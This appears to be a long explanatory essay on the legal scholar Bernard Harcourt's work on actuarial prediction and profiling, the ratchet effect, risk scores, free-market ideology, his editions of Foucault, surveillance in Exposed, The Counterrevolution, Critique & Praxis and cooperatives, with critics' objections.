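Harcourt's next book, *Against Prediction* (2007), won the University of Chicago Press's Laing Prize in 2009. It criticizes the actuarial method, which is the use of group statistics to predict how an individual will behave and to decide how to treat that person. In an early example from the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 Illinois parolees and scored prisoners on 21 factors, such as work record and type of offense, to estimate who would break parole. Police profiling, in which officers search members of one group more often because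 that group offends more, follows the same logic. The first of Harcourt's three arguments against such methods is that profiling can increase crime.

An invented town has two groups. Group A has 200 people, of whom 20% offend, and group B has 800, of whom 10% offend. Police can make 100 searches and choose people at random within each group. At first they search 10% of each group. Then they shift searches toward A, because a search there is twice as likely to find an offender. Some people in A stop offending because they are now more likely to be searched, and some in B start because they are less likely to be. The table gives two possible results.

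| | Equal search rates | Profiling, A responds little | Profiling, A responds strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches of A and B | 20 and 80 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| Share of A who offend | 20% | 18% | 8% |
| Share of B who offend | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Total offenders | 120 | 132 | 112 |
| Offenders caught (average) | 12 | 15.6 | 9.6 |
| A's share of offenders | 33% | 27% | 14% |
| A's share of those caught | 33% | 69% | 50% |

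If A responds little, police catch more offenders while crime goes up. If A responds strongly, they catch fewer while crime goes down. The number of successful searches is therefore a poor measure of whether profiling works.

The result depends on elasticity, the percentage by which offending changes when the risk of a search changes. Moving one search from B to A prevents some crime in A and allows some in B, so total crime rises if the move allows more crime than it prevents. At the start both groups face the same search rate but A offends twice as much, so a given percentage change in offending means twice as many crimes in A as in B. The first searches that police move will therefore raise crime only if A's elasticity is less than half of B's.

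A might well be less responsive. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who reviewed the book, gives the example of a minority with few ways to earn a legal living. He compares Harcourt's argument with a known trick for beating security screening, in which plotters make harmless trips to learn which of them get searched and then send the others. Shalizi thinks Harcourt's version is in some ways better, because nobody has to plan anything. But the sociologist Peter Moskos finds the argument more intriguing "as theory than as practice", and doubts that it should rely so heavily on offenders weighing risks rationally.

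Police records can't settle whether profiling raises or reduces crime because, as Harcourt concedes in *Against Prediction*, the data on searches don't measure how much each group offends or how it responds to policing. He has shown that profiling could raise crime, which refutes the claim that it must reduce it, but he hasn't shown that profiling usually raises crime.

### The ratchet effect and the economists

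Harcourt's second argument needs fewer assumptions. When police search A at six times the rate of B, an offender in A is six times as likely to get caught as one in B, so A makes up 27% of offenders in the middle column but 69% of those caught. The mismatch also appears in the last column, where profiling reduces crime.

Harcourt calls this the ratchet effect because it can grow. Suppose police treat the 69% as A's share of crime and devote 69% of next year's searches to A. Even if nobody's behavior changes again, A's share of those caught rises to about 77%, and a year later to more than 83%. His definition of the effect, quoted in Diggit Magazine, covers everyone with a criminal justice contact, including those on probation or who only paid a fine. A record can make it harder to find work and lead to a longer sentence for a later conviction, so the extra searches may harm the group for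 years.

Economists judged profiling differently. In 2001 John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd reasoned that police who only want to find drugs will search whichever group has the higher hit rate, the share of searches that find something. Members of that group will then carry drugs less often, until hit rates are equal. Officers who dislike a group will keep searching it past that point, so its hit rate will be lower than the others'. On a Maryland highway, Black drivers were about 18% of motorists and 63% of the drivers police searched. But police found drugs on 34% of the Black drivers they searched and 32% of the white drivers, so the economists concluded that the police were not prejudiced against Black drivers.

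Harcourt replied that the purpose of policing is to reduce crime, and that equal hit rates do not show whether a search policy does so. Persico himself had shown in 2002 that making police treat two groups more equally can reduce crime under some conditions. Police could pass the hit-rate test, which is a test for prejudice, while increasing total crime.

A later reply to Harcourt, *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (online 2018), argues that profiling is always efficient if police do it properly. It also objects that the ratchet effect depends on assuming that profiling deters nobody and that police make an obvious mistake. The second objection counts against the yearly growth, which depends on police mistaking arrests for crime. But the first mismatch, 27% against 69%, appeared in an example where profiling did deter people and police made no such mistake. Police also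 do not know how strongly each group responds, which they would need to know to profile properly.

### Just punishment and risk scores

The third argument is about justice. Harcourt thinks people came to see risk as the right basis for punishment partly because researchers had learned to measure it. Most people would say a sentence should reflect what someone did, but an actuarial score may include age or employment, which can lengthen a sentence even though they don't make the crime any worse. In *Against Prevention*, the legal scholar Yoav Sapir accepts this critique and wants to extend it to the whole practice of locking people up to prevent future crimes.

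Harcourt's alternative is for police to search people at random and for judges to set sentences without predicting what the offender will do next. In the invented town, this means going back to equal search rates, which police would see as giving up catches. The sociologist Jack Katz, in an endorsement printed by Chicago Reference, praised the book but expected many people to dismiss the idea as "politically impractical, if not absurd". In 2011, Harcourt returned to the idea in an article with Tracey Meares on random searches and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches.

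By then reformers were promoting risk scores as a way to empty prisons by having judges release the people least likely to reoffend. Harcourt warned in "Risk as a Proxy for Race" that this would make racial inequality worse. Modern scoring tools rely heavily on a person's criminal record. Because police and courts have long treated Black Americans more harshly, he argued, a long record partly measures race, and the people released first will be disproportionately white. The ratchet effect he described in police searches therefore applies to risk scores too.

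Later research partly supports him. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) tested an algorithm on past bail decisions in New York City. In their simulation, it could have cut jailing by up to 42% without raising crime, and made large gains while also reducing racial disparities. Prediction therefore need not widen racial disparities if its designers aim to reduce them.

Real judges have used scores less effectively. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied Virginia, where judges saw a risk score before sentencing. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who are the most likely to reoffend, because they considered young people less to blame. Harcourt had feared that prediction would distort judges' sense of just punishment, but the Virginia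 judges partly followed that sense instead of the score.

### Asylums, prisons and free markets

Although Harcourt is a critic of prisons, he also found that higher rates of confinement in prisons and mental hospitals combined went with fewer homicides. Economists had been puzzled that imprisonment seemed to reduce violent crime after 1991 but not before. In a 2011 article, Harcourt used state figures from 1934 to 2001 and counted mental hospital patients together with prisoners. American mental hospitals had held more than half a million people in the mid-1950s, before states emptied them. The correlation he found does not prove that confinement prevented the killings. The hospital patients were also older than prisoners and more often female, so the two systems did not simply lock up the same people.

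In *The Illusion of Free Markets* (2011), Harcourt tried to explain why a country so suspicious of government has such large prisons. He traced the combination to the Physiocrats, a group of eighteenth-century French economists around François Quesnay. They believed the economy has a natural order that government should leave alone, and that the state's proper job is to punish people who violate that order. Harcourt found a similar division in the work of Chicago scholars such as Richard Posner, who described crime as a way of bypassing the market. He argued that people who think this way accept a large prison system even though they distrust government when it sets prices.

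Harcourt argues that the natural order of markets is an illusion, because every market depends on rules. He compared the eighteenth-century Paris police, who regulated the grain trade in minute detail, with the Chicago Board of Trade, which many regard as a model of free exchange. The Board also had detailed rules about who could trade, when and how. In his view, calling one market free and the other regulated hides the more useful question of who benefits from the rules.

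One serious objection is that some of the firmest believers in free markets have opposed harsh punishment. Milton Friedman, the best-known Chicago economist, argued against drug prohibition on free-market grounds from 1972 on, just before the prison population began to grow. Harcourt can answer that belief in free markets made harsh punishment easier for the public to accept, without leading every believer to support it. In that case, the belief cannot be the whole cause of prison growth. His history helps explain why so many Americans saw no contradiction between small government and large prisons, but it is less convincing on why the prisons grew when they did.

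## What did he take from Foucault, and what do his later books argue?

Harcourt has spent years editing Foucault's lectures for publication. He took from Foucault an interest in how governments decide which lawbreaking to tolerate and how people come to take part in their own control. He returns to both subjects in his later books on digital surveillance, counterinsurgency, political action and cooperatives.

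### Editing Foucault

From 1970 until his death, Foucault taught at the Collège de France, where professors lecture each year on their current research and anyone may attend. He had asked for no posthumous publications, but his heirs eventually allowed the lectures to be published because he had delivered them in public and tapes were circulating.

Harcourt edited two of these courses, *La Société punitive* (given in 1973, published in 2013) and *Théories et institutions pénales* (given in 1971–72, published in 2015). With the criminologist Fabienne Brion, he edited the lectures on confession that Foucault gave at Louvain, in Belgium, in 1981. He also prepared *Surveiller et punir*, the French original of *Discipline and Punish*, for the Pléiade, a prestigious French collection of classic authors. In 2024 he published a volume of Foucault's lectures and papers on Nietzsche. According to his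 *Bio*, he is also the English-language editor of a series of Foucault's early lectures and manuscripts at Columbia University Press.

The tapes of *La Société punitive* were missing, so Harcourt worked from a typed transcript Foucault had corrected and the handwritten notes he had lectured from. The editor of such a course settles the punctuation and paragraphs, puts passages Foucault skipped into footnotes, tracks down his quotations and allusions, and writes an essay on what he was reading and whom he was arguing with at the time. *Théories et institutions pénales* was harder because no recording or transcript has turned up. Its text comes from Foucault's notes alone, so readers get what he planned to say, which may differ from what he said.

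The two courses changed how scholars read *Discipline and Punish*. Marxist critics had complained that the book describes discipline spreading through prisons, schools and factories without explaining whose interests it served. Foucault addressed this much more directly in the 1973 lectures. He argued that eighteenth-century merchants put up with smuggling and similar offenses while these mainly hurt the king's tax collectors. Once the merchants kept more of their wealth in docks and warehouses, where workers could steal it, they wanted policing and prisons. Foucault used the word *illégalismes* for this kind of lawbreaking, which the authorities tolerate or punish depending on who has more power. He also compared prison with wages, because a court takes a convict's time as payment much as an employer buys a worker's time.

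These editions make it hard to maintain that Foucault ignored class conflict. But a lecture course is also a draft, and Foucault left some of this material out of the 1975 book or toned it down, possibly because he no longer believed it.

The Louvain lectures connect Foucault's books on punishment with his late studies of how people tell the truth about themselves, two periods of his work that readers had tended to separate. Foucault began with François Leuret, a nineteenth-century psychiatrist who put a patient under cold showers until the man admitted that he was mad. He then traced confession from ancient Greece through Christian monasteries to the criminal courts. He argued that modern courts expect defendants to explain who they are as well as admit what they did.

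### *Exposed*: surveillance through pleasure

Foucault's best-known image of surveillance is the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. Guards in a central tower can see into every cell, but the prisoners cannot see the guards, so they behave as if someone were always watching. In *Exposed*, Harcourt (2015) argued that the panopticon no longer describes how surveillance works, because people enjoy posting photographs and wearing fitness trackers, whereas prisoners do not choose their cells. According to The Intercept's *Why Do We Expose Ourselves* (2016), he also finds George Orwell's *1984* insufficient, because Orwell did not foresee that surveillance could make use of pleasure.

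Harcourt calls the result the "expository society", in which people willingly expose their lives through digital services that companies and governments use to watch them. He told Lee and Shapiro that this kind of surveillance is "much more powerful because it works via our own desire".

The book also describes a technique that Harcourt calls "doppelgänger logic". A streaming service or online shop finds users whose past choices nearly match a customer's and offers the customer what those users liked, whereas the actuarial method he had criticized in *Against Prediction* judges people by their group. Every click adds data that improves the match, so people produce the data by enjoying themselves. Intelligence agencies can then obtain much of it from the companies, as Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency (NSA) showed in 2013.

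People's willingness to share data depends on the kind of data. The New Republic's *Why We Trade Privacy for Facebook Likes* discusses the Fitbits that people buy alongside the phone and email records that the NSA collects. But people don't make phone calls because they enjoy creating a record, as they might enjoy posting a holiday picture, and many need a smartphone or an email account for work. In a 2015 survey by Joseph Turow and colleagues, 58% of Americans wanted control over what marketers learned about them but had accepted that they had little. When Apple made iPhone apps ask permission to track users across other companies' apps and websites in 2021, most people refused.

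The publisher's description of *Exposed*, which BookCurl reprints, says that we crave exposure "or we give in ambivalently, despite our reservations". The ambivalent may well be the larger group when it comes to being tracked, as opposed to posting. Harcourt's account explains social media well, but much other surveillance relies on default settings and a lack of alternatives.

If people mostly give in because they lack alternatives, changing the law or the default settings may achieve more than asking individuals to resist. Harcourt calls for disobedience, from encrypting personal data to leaking government secrets. He had already written about disobedience in *Occupy* (2013), a book on the Occupy Wall Street movement with W. J. T. Mitchell and the anthropologist Michael Taussig. There he distinguished civil disobedience, which breaks a law but accepts the political system, from "political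 disobedience", which rejects the way people are governed altogether. In *Careless talk will cost us*, the privacy scholar Paul Bernal (2015) wrote that the evidence in *Exposed* makes it easy to think resistance is futile, but that understanding the problem was a necessary first step.

Harcourt has said little in public about artificial intelligence since 2023. In May 2025, he wrote in *A Modern Counterrevolution*, published in The Ideas Letter, that AI and other technology were turning more American workers into contractors without job security or employer health insurance. A year later, in *Une théorie moderne de la coopération pour le XXIe siècle*, he spoke to De Pas (2026) about a new book on AI and truth that contained more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations generated by AI. He wondered whether AI invents things because people so badly want to find what they are looking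 for. "Perhaps we have taught these machines to imitate our hallucinations," he said in French. He made the remark in passing and offered no evidence for it.

### *The Counterrevolution*

*Exposed* left open what governments do with all this information. In *The Counterrevolution* (2018), Harcourt answers that the United States now governs its own people with methods that armies developed to defeat rebels.

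French and British officers worked out these methods in the 1950s and 1960s, when they were fighting independence movements in Algeria, Malaya and other colonies. David Galula, a French commander in Algeria, assumed that any population contains a small minority for the cause, a small minority against it and a neutral majority. From this Harcourt derives a strategy with three parts:

1. Collect information on everyone, in order to identify the hostile minority.
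2. Eliminate or neutralize that minority.
3. Win the loyalty of the majority, or at least keep it passive.

The US Army and Marine Corps adopted Galula's division of the population almost word for word in their 2006 counterinsurgency manual. Harcourt finds all three parts of the strategy inside the United States too. The NSA's mass surveillance collected the information. Police forces received surplus military equipment and used it against protesters, as in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. Social media and a presidency run like reality television kept the majority entertained. He sees an early example in COINTELPRO, the FBI program that set out to "neutralize" Martin Luther King Jr., the Black Panthers and others.

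Harcourt argues that the United States has no insurgency to fight, and that its government has instead turned Muslims, undocumented immigrants and Black protesters into an internal enemy. He also disagrees with the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who holds that Western governments rule through a permanent "state of exception" in which they suspend the law. Harcourt thinks they act legally, with lawyers' memos and court approval.

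Rosa Brooks (2018) began her *Washington Post* review, *When Counterinsurgency Tactics Move From The Battlefield To The Home Front*, by asking what Pokémon Go has in common with CIA waterboarding, the NSA and Trump's proposed border wall. She expected many readers to be tempted to answer "Nothing". Her summary of the 2006 manual also points to a difficulty for Harcourt, because the manual forbids torture. Under it, commanders must win acceptance from the uncommitted middle and balance military and nonmilitary means. The CIA waterboarded prisoners in 2002 and 2003, before the manual existed. Harcourt can reply that the French, whose ideas the manual borrowed, routinely used torture in Algeria.

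The police equipment is harder to fit into his account because Congress set up the transfer program in the 1990s, largely for the war on drugs. Harcourt now counts the war on drugs as an earlier offensive in the same counterrevolution, along with McCarthyism and Nixon's crackdown on antiwar protesters. This makes his account more consistent, but also so broad that it is hard to think of a harsh policy since 1950 that would not count. He has good evidence that particular ideas traveled from colonial wars into American military doctrine, but less evidence that they caused the changes in policing.

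### Trump's second term

In the essay for The Ideas Letter, Harcourt applied the theory to the first hundred days of Trump's second term and called them the "demolition phase" of a new offensive. He rejected the word "fascist" as too closely tied to mid-twentieth-century Europe, and "authoritarian" as bland. He also wrote that Trump had not staged a coup, since he had won the election and was obeying most court orders.

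His three-part model had changed by then. In 2018 it began with gathering information to find internal enemies, but in 2025 it began with creating them. Harcourt gives the example of Trump blaming diversity programs for a fatal air collision in Washington before knowing anything about the cause. Harcourt suggests calling this an "illusionist counterrevolution" because the revolution Trump claims to be fighting does not exist.

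The part about winning over the majority fits less well. Galula wanted to rally the neutral majority, but Harcourt describes daily spectacles that please Trump's base and notes that the president's overall ratings had fallen to record lows.

Several of Harcourt's examples came from Columbia. The Trump administration had detained Mahmoud Khalil and Mohsen Mahdawi, Columbia students and permanent residents who had protested over the war in Gaza, and was trying to deport them. Immigration officers had deported Nascimento Blair, a former scholar in the university's Justice-in-Education program, to Jamaica. Harcourt applied Foucault's term *illégalismes* to the students' cases and the cuts to university funding, arguing that the government was using unclear law to claim new powers.

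Officials had argued that because Hamas is on the list of foreign terrorist organizations, people who protested against Israel's war were supporting terrorism. Harcourt replied that the First Amendment protects the protesters' speech. He had already warned about the use of terror laws against students in a *Guardian* article on March 21, 2025. Its headline, as listed in *Advocate*, said this "could be worse than McCarthyism". In June he wrote in the *Guardian* that Trump's attack on Harvard had been decades in the making.

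### *Critique & Praxis*

Harcourt ended the 2025 essay without recommending a course of action. In *Critique & Praxis* (2020), which won Columbia's Lionel Trilling Prize in 2021, he had explained why he was reluctant to tell others what to do. Jacob Collins, in *Colliding Particles*, places the book in a decade when protest movements, from Occupy to Black Lives Matter, had outpaced political theory.

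Harcourt argues that neither theory nor action should have priority, whereas critical theorists usually assume that people have to see through false beliefs about society before they can change it. He thinks someone who joins a protest or takes a case should use the experience to correct the theory, then use the corrected theory to question the next action, and keep repeating the process. He also wants to replace Lenin's question "What is to be done?" with "What more shall I do?", because he thinks only the person who takes a risk has the right to choose it. He applies this question to his own career in the last hundred pages or so.

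In his review of *Critique and Praxis*, the philosopher Daniele Lorenzini (2020) admired the book and compared it with Foucault's late idea of "politics as an ethics", which means constantly checking what one thinks against what one does. He acknowledged that this approach seems to put the whole burden on the individual, but replied that Harcourt also invites others to join him and that the Columbia Center for Contemporary Critical Thought gives them a place to do so.

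Frieder Vogelmann (2021), in *Lonely and beyond truth*, called the book brave but raised the two objections in his title. Lorenzini's point about the center partly answers the charge of loneliness, but a seminar is a small group, and a strike or an election campaign needs many people to agree on a course of action. The objection about truth is more serious. Harcourt wants critics to keep unmasking illusions, yet he holds that everything is interpretation and that there is no final truth. A critic who calls a belief an illusion is claiming that it is false, and has to be able to defend that claim.

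Harcourt has not kept strictly to his own question, "What more shall I do?" In October 2025 he took up Lenin's wording again in *What Is To Be Done about the Radical Far-Right?* (Harcourt, 2025). He noted that Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon had called himself a Leninist who wanted to "smash the state", and argued that the Left should reclaim Lenin's way of thinking. This is advice to a whole political movement, which suggests that his own question was too narrow for the crisis he saw.

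### Coöperism

Harcourt makes his positive proposal in *Cooperation* (2023), which he wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic. The French version, *Le Coopérisme*, came out on March 19, 2026, according to Fondation Maison des Sciences de l'Homme's *Le coopérisme* (2026). He took the idea for the name from the French economist Charles Gide, who in 1929 retitled his own book on the subject *Le Coopératisme* to make clear that he meant a whole social system.

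Under coöperism, people would meet each of their needs through an organization they run themselves. They would work in worker cooperatives, live in housing cooperatives, bank at credit unions and insure themselves through mutual companies. In a typical worker cooperative, the employees own the firm, elect its board with one vote each and decide what to do with the profits. Harcourt told De Pas that markets would remain, since they are much older than capitalism. Cooperatives would grow inside the present economy and eventually replace firms owned by outside investors. He counts more than three million cooperatives and mutuals already, and says their members make up over 12% of the world's population.

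One of his examples is Cooperative Home Care Associates in New York. In *A New Theory of Cooperation to Tackle Crises Such as Climate Change* (Glasberg, 2023), he says it has around 1,600 worker-owners. The worker-owners are home health aides who help elderly and disabled people with washing, dressing and meals. The job is usually badly paid and insecure, and ownership gives the aides a say in how the company schedules and trains them. But they cannot vote themselves much higher pay, because most of the money for this kind of care comes from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

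A more general problem, according to Marx, was that worker-run factories would reproduce the defects of the old economy even though they were the first sign of a new one. Harcourt takes Marx to mean that cooperatives follow the same logic of profit as capitalist firms. In *Thoughts on Marx, Balibar, and Cooperation*, he replied that it was counterproductive to call cooperatives both defective and a necessary step toward communism, since this makes nobody feel good about joining one. This reply addresses morale, but a cooperative with high morale can still go bankrupt if it does not make money. Fagor, an appliance maker in Spain's Mondragon group of cooperatives, went bankrupt in 2013 after the group refused to keep lending to it.

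Other economic evidence is more encouraging, though not all of it favors Harcourt. John Pencavel and colleagues (2006) compared Italian worker cooperatives with conventional firms and found that the cooperatives paid about 14% less on average but had more stable employment. Cooperatives can survive in a market, and some workers may prefer a safer job to a higher wage, but lower pay makes it harder to see how cooperatives would drive out their competitors.

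Climate change is Harcourt's main reason for urgency. He argues that the members of a cooperative take care of the local environment because they live there, unlike distant shareholders. This makes sense for a polluted river, but carbon dioxide mostly harms people elsewhere. A cooperative can also mine coal, as the Welsh miners who bought the Tower Colliery in the 1990s did until 2008. Harcourt accepts that cooperatives cannot replace national and global climate policy.

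He also presents coöperism as a way around deadlocked politics, because people can start a cooperative without winning an election. In *Un nouveau monde de démocratie coopérative est à notre portée*, a 2026 review in the left-wing newspaper *L'Humanité*, Jean-Christophe le Duigou asked whether this was only a reformist strategy of many small revolutions in place of the big one. More recently, in *Zohran Mamdani, Eugene Debs, and Jawaharlal Nehru*, Harcourt praised Mamdani, the New York mayor, as a model of someone who constantly tests political projects against philosophical principles. This praise raises a different doubt, because Mamdani had to win an election before he could try to introduce any of the policies Harcourt lists there, which include free buses, universal child care and city-owned grocery stores.
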